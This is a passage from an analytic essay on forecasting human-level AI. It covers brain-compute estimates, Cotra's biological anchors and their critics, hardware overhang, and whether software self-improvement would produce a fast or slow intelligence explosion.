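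The genome argument is some reason to think that a compact procedure exists, but it doesn't show how long the search will take. There are 2^200,000,000 possible programs of 25 million bytes, and almost all of them are useless. Myers was also right that Kurzweil never said how much of the necessary knowledge scientists already had or how to measure its growth, so calling that growth exponential didn't give a date.

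### How far hardware has improved AI in practice

According to *Why early singularities are softer*, Shulman and Sandberg reviewed evidence from different areas of AI in 2010 and found a link between hardware and performance, though it was weak in many domains. Faster machines had brought impressive gains in chess, text processing, computer vision and the automated evolution of algorithms. They had also let researchers use larger datasets, and the growth of computing had drawn more clever people into the field. But better software often improved performance more. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no comparable increase in machine intelligence.

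Shulman and Sandberg suspected that progress depends on rare insights that must come one after another. In that case, 10,000 researchers working for a year probably couldn't match 1,000 working for ten. But if Moravec was right that AI programs didn't benefit from the growth in computing power before 1990, their billionfold figure overstates the increase available to AI. Their review also came two years before AlexNet, so it lacked the strongest evidence for the importance of hardware.

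The clearest measurements come from chess. A chart from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy shows computer chess ratings rising in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years while computing power grew exponentially. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* puts the gain from each doubling of hardware at 30 to 60 rating points. A 100-point advantage gives an expected score of 64 per cent, and gaining it through hardware alone would take two or three doublings. Where performance depends on hardware in this way, steady progress requires exponential growth in computing power, and progress slows when that growth slows.

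Better software can greatly reduce the hardware needed for a given level of chess. *Measuring hardware overhang* found that the modern chess program Stockfish can match Deep Blue's rating on a 100-megahertz home-computer processor from 1994. Such a chip performs at most about 100 MIPS, compared with the 3 million that Moravec credited to Deep Blue. The hardware for world-champion chess was therefore in people's homes three years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but Stockfish didn't appear until 2008, so the software lag for that program on that chip was at least fourteen years. Stockfish's development also relied heavily on later hardware, because its developers test their changes by running thousands of games on volunteers' computers.

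Faster hardware may not help until someone finds the right algorithm, as happened with Go. In the 1990s the strongest Go programs relied on hand-coded knowledge, and some gained nothing from a faster processor. In the 2000s, programmers began using Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by playing out many games from it. Go programs then improved with each doubling of computing power, much as chess programs did.

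*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that, across a wider range of problems, gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware. The algorithmic gains mostly came in small steps, which doesn't fit well with the idea that progress requires long waits for rare insights. In image recognition, researchers reduced the computation needed to reach AlexNet's performance 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* estimates that more than three-quarters of the algorithmic progress it measured came from using computing power more effectively, and the rest from using data more effectively.

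The two kinds of progress are also hard to separate. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 language model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 31 million on more powerful chips for its Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* attributes much of the saving to better algorithms but notes that the most important ones work best at large scale. Researchers with little hardware might not have discovered how good those algorithms were. This supports a moderate version of Moravec's claim, in which hardware determines how fast much of the software improves but can't guarantee that researchers will find the necessary ideas.

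### Parity dates against events

If a computer matched the brain some years ago and human-level AI still hasn't arrived, the software lag is at least that long. The table applies this to four brain estimates, each with two standards for parity. The dates for the first computer come from the standard supercomputer speed test, except for the last, which uses the theoretical peak of the Colossus 2 data centre in 16-bit arithmetic. The dates for the $10,000 standard use the average price of AI chips at the end of 2025 and assume that performance per dollar grows by 49 per cent a year.

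| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | First computer that fast | $10,000 of chips that fast | Lag by 2026, first computer | Lag by 2026, $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 2005 | 2020 | 21 years | 6 years |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's central figure) | 2008 | 2026 | 18 years | just beginning |
| 10^17 (top of Carlsmith's range) | 2018 | about 2038 | 8 years | not begun |
| 10^21 (Dettmers) | about 2026 | about 2061 | just beginning | not begun |

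A single chip reached 10^15 FLOP/s in 2022, when Nvidia released the H100 at a price of very roughly $30,000. Measured from then, the lag is four years so far, well within the two or three decades allowed in the usual versions of the argument. The lag exceeds twenty years only if a low estimate of the brain's computing power is compared with the world's best supercomputer. That test is harsh, because those supercomputers ran physical simulations and AI researchers could rarely use them. If the brain estimate is 10^21 FLOP/s, human-level AI would hardly be late, even though that much computing power still costs about $11 billion in chips.

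Moravec's forecast that cheap computers would match the human brain's processing power in the 2020s has held up well, since $1,000 bought almost 10^14 operations a second at the end of 2025. But he didn't expect the software to be complete by then. In 1998 he thought machines would need about another half-century to reach the highest human skills.

As of late 2026, AI systems can write software, solve mathematical problems that are hard for specialists, and converse fluently on almost any subject. They are less dependable on long projects, where people still choose most of the goals and check the results. No robot has the all-round physical skill of an ordinary adult. Whether these systems count as human-level AI depends on the definition, but they cannot do all the cognitive work that a person can.

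AI has not acquired human abilities in the order Moravec expected. He compared human skills to a landscape that computing power would gradually flood, with theorem proving and chess in the foothills and social interaction, locomotion and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. Conversation has turned out to be much easier for AI than housework. Processing speed alone can't explain this, but the supply of training data might, since the internet contains an enormous amount of text and very little about how objects feel when handled.

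Current systems are also evidence that the skills they already have don't require 10^21 FLOP/s. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. Even if it used every parameter in a multiplication and an addition for each fragment of a word, producing ten fragments a second, which is faster than people talk, would take about 1.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, plus some extra to process earlier text. That is tens of millions of times below Dettmers's figure. The skills that machines still lack may need far more computation, but it is hard to see why they would need that much more.

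In 2023, Byrnes estimated a 75 per cent chance that a single gaming computer of the time could run an AI as good at inventing new science as the mathematician John von Neumann. His main reason is that simulating a mechanism takes much more computation than doing its job directly. For example, a laptop can multiply two numbers orders of magnitude faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. He guesses that using the brain's learning methods without simulating its neurons might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 100, though he doesn't justify that number.

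Byrnes is also quite confident that such an AI will need important new ideas. If he is right on both points, parity has already passed, and we can't tell from hardware trends how much longer the ideas will take. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who wouldn't be surprised if human-level AI could eventually run on a home computer from 1995, after perhaps a hundred or a thousand years of human ingenuity. We can't base a forecast on parity in that sense, because the lag after it could last for centuries.

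Some of the lag since 2022 may still be due to insufficient hardware, because training a system takes far more computation than running it. A laboratory that could afford to run human-level AI might not be able to afford to train it until years later, even if it already knew how.

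## Forecasts built on the computation needed for training

In machine learning, training means adjusting a network's parameters over a very large number of examples. Carlsmith, summarising his study of the brain for Open Philanthropy, pointed out that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly. Moravec and Kurzweil had to guess how long the software would take. If training can produce it, part of that guess becomes a question about hardware, namely how much training compute is enough and when somebody will be able to pay for it.

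The brain estimate still matters, because training a system means running it many times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned from about 5 million games of Go. Roughly:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds of training

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words, however fast the computer is.

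### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked when an AI project could afford to train a "transformative model", a single model that would amount to transformative AI when run in many copies. She warned that the draft might contain errors and did not represent Open Philanthropy's official view.

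She first estimated how much compute training would require with 2020 methods. She treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation went into "training" it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists her answers, which she called biological anchors.

The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation one brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is the amount all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons appeared. To estimate the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, with an average computing capacity equal to a nematode worm's.

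The three neural network anchors assume a network that does about as much computation per subjective second as a brain, with as many parameters as present-day networks have for that amount of computation. Scaling laws, the measured relations between a network's size and the data it needs, then give the number of training examples, but not how much experience counts as one example. Cotra called this the effective horizon length, the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. A program that judges whether a sentence is true gets feedback at the end of the sentence, while one that learns to run a company might wait months. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

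The genome anchor uses the same running compute but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. It assumes a long horizon because natural selection acts on a genome over years of life.

| Anchor | Horizon length | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | – | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | years | 10^33 | 10% |
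| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | – | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

Her second step was to project when somebody could afford these amounts. She assumed that:

- the price of computation halves every 2.5 years or so, levelling off after a millionfold fall
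- better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor
- spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the GDP of the richest country, a ceiling she based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project

Multiplying these trends together gives the growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for training every 2.5 years, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year.

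A rough calculation comes close to her result. The most advanced model of 2020, GPT-3, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The medium-horizon anchor, where the middle of her weighting falls, is 3 × 10^11 times higher. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would close that gap in 29 years, by 2049. This calculation leaves out the rapid growth she expected before 2025 and the later ceilings. Her full model gave a probability of about 8 per cent before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

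### One lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to compare with real systems. A person is about 30 after 10^9 seconds, so with Carlsmith's central figure for the brain:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

According to *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (Byrnes, 2021), that much computation cost about $10 million in 2019. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that played the game StarCraft II, had already used a tenth as much. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 times the lifetime amount, and training xAI's Grok 4 (2025) took about 5 × 10^26, or 500 times.

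Cotra expected training to need more than one lifetime's worth of computation, so she multiplied that amount by a factor centred on 1,000. She did this partly because many models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and partly because human technology tends to use much more energy than its natural counterparts. This gives 10^27 FLOP. She then ruled out amounts so small that companies would already have succeeded with them, which raised the median to the 10^28 FLOP in the table.

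The largest training runs have probably passed that figure too, because her anchors assume the methods of 2020. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that better training techniques and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. That compounds to a factor of about 240 over five years, so Grok 4's training was equivalent to roughly 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. Nothing comparable to the Industrial Revolution has followed. Unless wider use of present systems turns out to bring such a change, the lifetime anchor is too low for the methods that companies now use. Cotra gave it a weight of only 5 per cent for a similar reason. Several companies could already have afforded such a run if it produced a transformative model, and none had done so.

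Byrnes's answer is that if the brain learns by an undiscovered algorithm fundamentally different from deep learning, the failure of large training runs is no evidence about how much computation that algorithm needs. He also thinks Cotra's factor of 1,000 partly counts the same inefficiency twice, because the conversion from neurons to FLOP/s already includes a large allowance for chips being less efficient than the brain. On the hardware he had in mind, 10^15 FLOP/s would draw about 200 kilowatts, or 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts.

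Byrnes would set the factor well below 1 once engineers learned to run the algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons. On these assumptions, he thought it plausible (a probability above 25 per cent) that training would cost less than $10 million and that industrial-scale systems would follow within ten years of the discovery.

The double-counting argument seems right about energy, but it doesn't answer Cotra's point about data. Current methods need far more examples than a child gets, and Byrnes avoids this problem only by assuming a different learning algorithm.

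### Where the forecast went wrong

In 2022, two years after the draft, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had explained the model to a wide audience in *Biological Anchors* (2022), wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that a date in the 2050s no longer looked plausible. He concluded that most of Cotra's assumptions had held up and that most of the error came from one bad estimate, of algorithmic progress.

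Cotra projected that algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, whereas Alexander uses an estimate of 200 per cent, or a threefold gain. Over six years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 5 and the second by about 730.

Cotra's main evidence came from image recognition, where the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years for a transformative model, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but could not yet measure progress towards such a model. The adjustment was reasonable but went in the wrong direction. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, which leave more room for improvement, than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part of her forecast than on any other.

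Her projections of spending and chip prices were close. She did not account for longer training runs, which added a little more growth. Overall, by Alexander's figures, effective compute was expected to grow 3.6-fold a year and actually grew 10.7-fold. *Takeoff speeds update* makes a similar comparison for a later model by Tom Davidson, with expected growth of about 2.5-fold and actual growth of about 12-fold.

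Davidson's 2023 model builds on Cotra's and adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures into it in 2025, the estimate moved to 2030. In the rough calculation above, the date for reaching the medium-horizon anchor also moves, from 2049 to 2031, if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from 2020 and the brain estimate stays the same.

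Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identified a related weakness in 2022. Cotra gave a range for the training compute required but used single values for some of the growth rates, so the model's range of dates was too narrow. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

None of this confirms the anchors. A corrected date of about 2030 agrees with what many people in the field expect, but they could all be wrong, and nobody will know how much training compute human-level AI needs until somebody has trained it.

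### A brain estimate a thousand times higher

If matching the brain takes 10^18 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, the lifetime anchor rises a thousandfold, because the length of a lifetime doesn't change. The genome anchor rises by the same factor, because its number of parameters comes from the genome and doesn't change either. The evolution anchor depends on the nervous systems of worms, so it rises only if neurons in general need the extra computation.

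The neural network anchors can rise much more. A network that does a thousand times as much computation per subjective second also has a thousand times as many parameters, and a larger network needs more training examples. If the data grows in proportion to the parameters, total training compute rises by a factor of a million, or somewhat less if the data grows more slowly. When a forecaster uses the brain to size a neural network, an error in the brain estimate therefore counts up to twice on a logarithmic scale, once for the size of the model and once for its training data.

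| Growth in effective compute | Delay if training needs 10^3 times more | Delay if training needs 10^6 times more |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 times a year (Alexander's figure for recent growth) | 3 years | 6 years |
| 2.5 times a year (Cotra's assumptions after 2025) | 8 years | 15 years |
| 1.7 times a year (Cotra's assumptions once spending reaches its ceiling) | 12 years | 25 years |

For the medium-horizon anchor, the millionfold increase moves the rough date from 2049 to 2064 at Cotra's pace, or later if spending reaches its ceiling before then. At the recent pace, it moves the date from 2031 to 2037. With the original brain estimate, switching from Cotra's pace to the recent one moves the date 18 years earlier. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress moves it by about 14 years, roughly as much as a thousandfold error in the brain estimate does at Cotra's pace.

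The top row is the least safe to extrapolate because spending cannot keep rising at its recent rate for long. For a forecaster who expects investment to level off around 2030, a better estimate of the extra delay would be closer to the bottom row.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that biological estimates of this sort are useless for dating AI, whichever quantity they start from. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined dialogue with Moravec, Kurzweil, Open Philanthropy and others, he argues that the date depends on three things:

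1. how much computing power is available
2. how much people know about building minds
3. how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge

Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but they have no good measure of the second and know almost nothing about the third. Biology provides a single data point, the amount of computation that evolution needed, and evolution's methods were very different from an engineer's.

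Yudkowsky compares forecasting AI from computation with forecasting it from energy use. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People can see that this comparison is silly because they know how differently brains and chips use power. He expects that anyone who knew how brains and future AI systems use computation would find comparing their FLOP equally silly.

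He adds that an estimate of the computation needed by today's best known method will predictably be too high for a system built decades later, because knowledge accumulates and researchers look for methods that need less computation. He doubts that anyone will reach human-level AI in 2040 by putting a model with 300 trillion parameters through ten trillion rounds of training.

Cotra's model does assume that better algorithms will reduce the computation needed, but Yudkowsky thought that methods don't improve at a steady rate. He argued that if the computation needed for a task halves every two or three years, 2006 methods with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power should have played Go at a professional level. He thought this absurd, since the techniques behind AlphaGo barely existed in 2006. This is his most concrete argument, and a good one against applying a smooth rate over decades.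 Cotra had partly allowed for it by treating breakthroughs, which make an impossible task feasible, separately from steady improvement.

He also cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasts always put human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's median in 2020 was 2050.

The main reply is that the anchors give a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive. Training one giant network is an unusually brute-force approach, so by the time somebody can afford it, transformative AI will probably have been built that way or by a cheaper method. Cotra had written that her model probably overestimated the probability for the first few years, when other obstacles such as regulation could intervene, and underestimated it for the distant future, when researchers would have found other routes. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, argued that most of Yudkowsky's criticism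 doesn't apply to a forecast read this way.

Karnofsky was also unimpressed by Platt's law. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew people who had used the same report to reach medians of 15 years or less, so the method did not automatically produce a forecast of 30 years. He considered Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI by about 2010 good by the standards of such predictions, because most people at the time ignored the possibility altogether.

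Treating the computation requirement as an upper bound addresses the objection that AI may not resemble a brain, but it weakens the case for 2050 as a median, because the median should then come earlier. Cotra judged that opposing considerations roughly offset this, but she could not calculate by how much. The bound also fails if brute force doesn't work at all. Yudkowsky suspected that it wouldn't, and that a scaled-up GPT design would stall not far beyond GPT-3.

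Yudkowsky has done badly on that point. Systems descended from GPT-3 now write software and solve difficult mathematical problems, and Alexander adds that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared by early 2026. But Yudkowsky had reasoned that AI would come sooner than Cotra's date either because deep learning worked quickly or because researchers found something better, and Alexander thinks the first is happening. Yudkowsky was right about the direction of Cotra's error. The error was in how fast knowledge reduces the computation needed, which he had said was what forecasters knew least about.

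*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) gives Yudkowsky more credit, arguing that letting models compute for longer before they answer, which became important in 2024, is the kind of change he had in mind. It also objects to averaging the anchors. In a chain of five guesses, each off by a factor of two, the errors usually combine to less than a factor of five, but if one guess has no connection with reality, averaging it with others doesn't help. The essay's example is the evolution anchor, where nematodes account for over 90 per cent of the computation although they have no obvious bearing on how humans evolved.

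Alexander had answered that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing them barely changes the date. This supports the date more than the method, because it means the forecast depends on the neural network anchors. Those use the brain only to set the size of the network, and their other inputs come from experience with machine learning.

### GATE and the move to measured trends

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) keeps Cotra's link between computation and ability but drops the single threshold. In this economic model, investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which developers divide between training and inference (running trained systems). Training compute determines what share of work tasks AI can do, and inference compute determines how many "digital workers" are available for those tasks. Automation raises economic output, some of which pays for more computing.

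GATE credits Moravec and Cotra as inspirations for this link between computing power and automation. Estimates of the brain's computing power affect both the training compute needed to automate every task and the computing power needed to run each digital worker. Users can change the requirement for full automation to test a higher brain estimate.

In Cotra's model, growth in computing follows a preset path, so a thousandfold increase in the training requirement simply postpones the date when it is met. In GATE, systems that can do only some tasks already add to output and help pay for the next round of investment, which could shorten the delay. But investment also depends on how profitable AI is, so if a higher requirement means that AI automates less work at first, growth in computing could slow too. GATE leaves out limits on data and represents all algorithmic progress by a single number,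 so it may miss other causes of delay.

Many recent forecasters start from measurements of AI systems instead of the brain. The research organisation METR measures the tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person, and forecasters extrapolate the growth in that time. According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, praised Cotra's framework but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimate of the training compute needed.

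In 2020, forecasters had little to extrapolate except computing power, and they needed some way to estimate how much of it human-level AI would require. Now they have several years of data on what AI systems can do. These data already reflect better algorithms and longer training, so forecasters don't have to estimate the effect of each separately. The lifetime and evolution anchors, two estimates of the computation needed for training, differ by 13 orders of magnitude, or about 43 doublings. Forecasters who disagree about whether AI must handle month-long or year-long tasks differ by fewer than four doublings of task length.

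Forecasts based on the trend in task length still need a threshold, which the trend doesn't provide. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, guessed that AI would begin to improve itself in earnest once it could handle tasks of between a few weeks and a few months. That judgement about research work could be wrong for reasons unrelated to brains, such as if METR's tasks are tidier than real projects, or if AI systems can complete long tasks but choose bad ones.

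## How a delay changes the speed of the transition

Forecasts based on training compute give a date for human-level AI, but not the speed of the transition that follows. As Shulman and Sandberg argued, that speed depends partly on whether hardware or software was the last thing researchers needed to build human-level AI.

### Late software and late hardware

Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* assumes that an AI's effective intelligence depends on how much fast hardware it gets. More hardware can let it run faster, think better or exist in more copies. Salamon (2011), a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, put speed first. Unlike a biological mind, which runs at a fixed rate, software can move to a faster machine, so an AI that arrives late could think much faster than a person from its first day.

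If hardware is the limit, researchers build human-level AI as soon as they can afford a machine to run it on. That machine will be among the largest in the world and will have little capacity for extra copies of the AI. The AI can then help improve itself, but its contribution grows only as fast as the supply of hardware. Sandberg expected this kind of transition to begin at about the pace of Moore's law.

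If software is the limit, the hardware available when the program is finished will exceed what it needs to run, a situation called a hardware overhang. Its developers can immediately run many copies of it, or faster or larger versions, so a rapid intelligence explosion becomes possible. Sandberg considered this the more dangerous case because most societies would be unprepared after years of disappointing progress. Developers would also have little time to make the AI docile, and the advantage of being first would tempt them to neglect safety.

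He concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual Singularity, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He thought it would be hard to make a coherent case for a Singularity that was both late and smooth.

### Counting the copies

The size of an overhang is a simple division:

copies = computing power available / running compute of one copy

Suppose that a company has a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s and that human-level AI needs 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. The cluster can run 10^5 copies of the AI. If the software takes ten more years and clusters grow 2.5-fold a year, the cluster will have about 10^24 FLOP/s and be able to run 10^9 copies. If each copy does one person's work, the company will start with the equivalent of over a quarter of the world's workforce instead of the staff of one large firm.

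Now suppose the software is ready on time but matching the brain takes 10^19 FLOP/s. The company again waits ten years for a cluster of 10^24 FLOP/s, but each copy needs 10^4 times as much computing power, so the cluster runs 10^5 copies. The higher requirement uses up all the hardware growth during the delay.

| Reason for the delay | Cluster at arrival (FLOP/s) | Needed per copy (FLOP/s) | Copies at arrival |
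|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 10^20 | 10^15 | 10^5 |
| Software takes ten more years | 10^24 | 10^15 | 10^9 |
| The brain needs 10^4 times as much | 10^24 | 10^19 | 10^5 |
| Hardware reaches 10^20 ten years late | 10^20 | 10^15 | 10^5 |
| Software takes ten more years, and the brain needs 100 times as much | 10^24 | 10^17 | 10^7 |

In the last row, the higher brain estimate doesn't delay the transition, because software arrives after the hardware either way, but it does make the overhang a hundred times smaller. Someone who expects software to be the bottleneck should therefore take evidence for a higher brain estimate as a reason to expect a softer transition rather than a later one.

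Sandberg's claim about late and smooth Singularities holds only if the brain estimate and the hardware trend are roughly right. He thought that cheap processors with human capacity by 2040 were pretty plausible, which left software as the only likely cause of a long delay. Someone who accepts Dettmers's estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain can consistently expect a late arrival with no overhang. At its peak speed, the Colossus 2 data centre could run about one copy of a brain under that estimate, compared with 1.5 million under Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15.

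However, this only holds if the higher requirement is a true minimum. If the first human-level AI needs 10^19 FLOP/s only because its designers used inefficient methods, and 10^15 would be enough, the overhang still exists. Once someone makes the program 10^4 times more efficient, the same cluster can run 10^9 copies. Studies of neurons can't rule this out because they don't measure the minimum computing power that human-level AI needs.

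### Training clusters, weaker systems and experiments

Sandberg pictured the hardware-limited AI as filling the machine it ran on. Machine learning makes that unlikely, because training a system takes far more computing power than running it. Forethought estimated in 2025 that a company able to train a frontier system could then use the same chips to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. It expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. In general:

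copies at arrival = training compute / (seconds of training × running compute of one copy)

An early AI would therefore have an overhang too. The formula also complicates the case of the higher brain requirement. If engineers use the brain to set the size of a neural network, and the training data grows in proportion to that size, a requirement 10^4 times higher raises training compute by a factor of 10^8. To train the system in the same time, the company in the example would need a cluster of 10^28 FLOP/s, which could run 10^9 copies even at 10^19 FLOP/s each. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the company would wait 20 years for that cluster and could then run as many copies as after the ten-year software delay.

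If training takes one human lifetime of experience instead, training compute rises only by the same factor as running compute, and the number of copies stays at 10^5. A late, smooth Singularity is therefore easier to defend if AI learns as efficiently as a person than if it learns like present networks.

Counting copies can also overstate how much work they do. Forethought points out that the first AI to match human researchers might need to think for thousands of seconds to produce what an expert produces in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people. This would make the start of the transition less abrupt, but perhaps not for long, since the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling quickly.

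Another objection is that weaker systems will use up the surplus first. Companies run the systems they have instead of leaving chips idle until human-level AI arrives. Forethought expects AI that can automate most research tasks to come before AI that can automate all of them, so the earlier systems will already have sped up research by the time the last tasks are automated.

Owners of the existing chips could still quickly switch them to a better system. But output would rise only by the new system's improvement over the one it replaced, rather than from zero to the output of human-level AI. Sandberg's sharp transition requires a long stretch of poor results followed by a breakthrough. Progress in language models has been much more continuous than that, so this objection is strong if they lead all the way to human-level AI.

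The third difficulty is that AI research needs experiments as well as researchers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as one of the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone. Researchers test ideas by training models, and chips that are running AI researchers can't be used for those experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90 per cent for experiments.

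Forethought argues that AI developers could get more out of a fixed stock of chips in several ways. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A very large AI workforce could also find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Nobody has a good estimate of how far extra labour can replace extra experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to measure this, by Whitfill and Wu, was inconclusive.

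A shortage of computing power for experiments matters more in an early transition than in a late one. A ten-year software delay multiplies the computing power available for experiments by 10^4, just as it does for running copies of the AI.

A more awkward problem for the overhang argument is that the cause of the delay could also slow progress afterwards. If human-level AI arrives late because progress depends on rare insights that come one after another, as Sandberg suspected, a billion artificial researchers may not reach the next insight much sooner than people would. Running the AI faster, as Salamon had in mind, partly solves this, because a mind that thinks ten times as fast has its insights in a tenth of the time, but it still has to wait for experiments to finish.

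### Returns to software research

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve their own software fast enough to accelerate progress even if nobody adds hardware. An overhang affects how many AI researchers there are at the start, but whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

Forethought illustrates the condition with an artificial researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, researchers know enough to double the AI's efficiency, so the same hardware runs two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen, the four copies need four and a half months. The number of copies doubles each time but the number of papers needed triples, so progress keeps slowing.

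If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. These times add up to 8 months, by which point progress in the model becomes infinite. In reality, physical limits would prevent this.

The measure r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software doubles when the AI's cognitive output on the same hardware doubles, whether through more copies or better ones. Once AI does all the research, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, slows if r is below 1, and stays exponential if r is exactly 1.

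Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With r at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year before progress slows further. With r at 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Forethought collected estimates of r, mostly by Epoch AI, based on past human research. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. A cruder estimate, which compares the typical improvement in algorithms of all kinds with the growth in the number of programmers, is about 4.

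Forethought then raises the estimate to between 1 and 4, because efficiency figures leave out new abilities and because gains from better training multiply with gains from better prompting and faster running. For a world with fixed hardware, it lowers the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year, which may have led to many of their discoveries. Both adjustments are matters of judgement, and each is about as large as the quantity in dispute. The final range includes values above and below 1, so these data can't show whether an explosion would happen.

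The value of r probably also depends on the date. It must eventually fall, because a fixed stock of hardware can't become more capable without limit. Forethought infers that an explosion is more likely if AI automates its own research soon, while software still has plenty of room to improve. This works against Shulman and Sandberg's argument, because although a later arrival allows more copies of the AI, each doubling of their research effort may improve software less. The drop in r should be smaller if the delay came from a missing idea, because the easiest improvements to a new kind of AI would not yet have been made.

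*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) develops a model in which higher baseline research productivity speeds up progress without affecting whether the feedback amplifies itself. A hardware overhang has much the same effect. In Forethought's simple model, 10^4 times as many copies make every doubling 10^4 times as fast. If r were 0.7, progress would still slow down, but software would double about 31 times before the pace fell to its starting level without the overhang. Real researchers would duplicate one another's work and run short of experiments long before that. Still, a transition could be very sharp without being an explosion in the strict sense.

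### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

Thorstad thinks that the claim that acceleration will be sustained is extraordinary, and that nobody has offered strong enough evidence for it. Fast growth often stops. In 1960, a well-known model extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and demographers now expect the population to peak.

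He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. He argues that using AI researchers doesn't help, because the problems are just as hard no matter who works on them.

This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but returns can diminish even when r is well above 1. In Thorstad's own example of chips, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, which meant that effort doubled a little over four times while chip capacity doubled about 21 times. That is roughly five doublings of capacity for each doubling of effort, which agrees with Forethought's estimate of 5 for graphics processors. If every doubling in chip capacity had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress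 would have accelerated despite the falling productivity.

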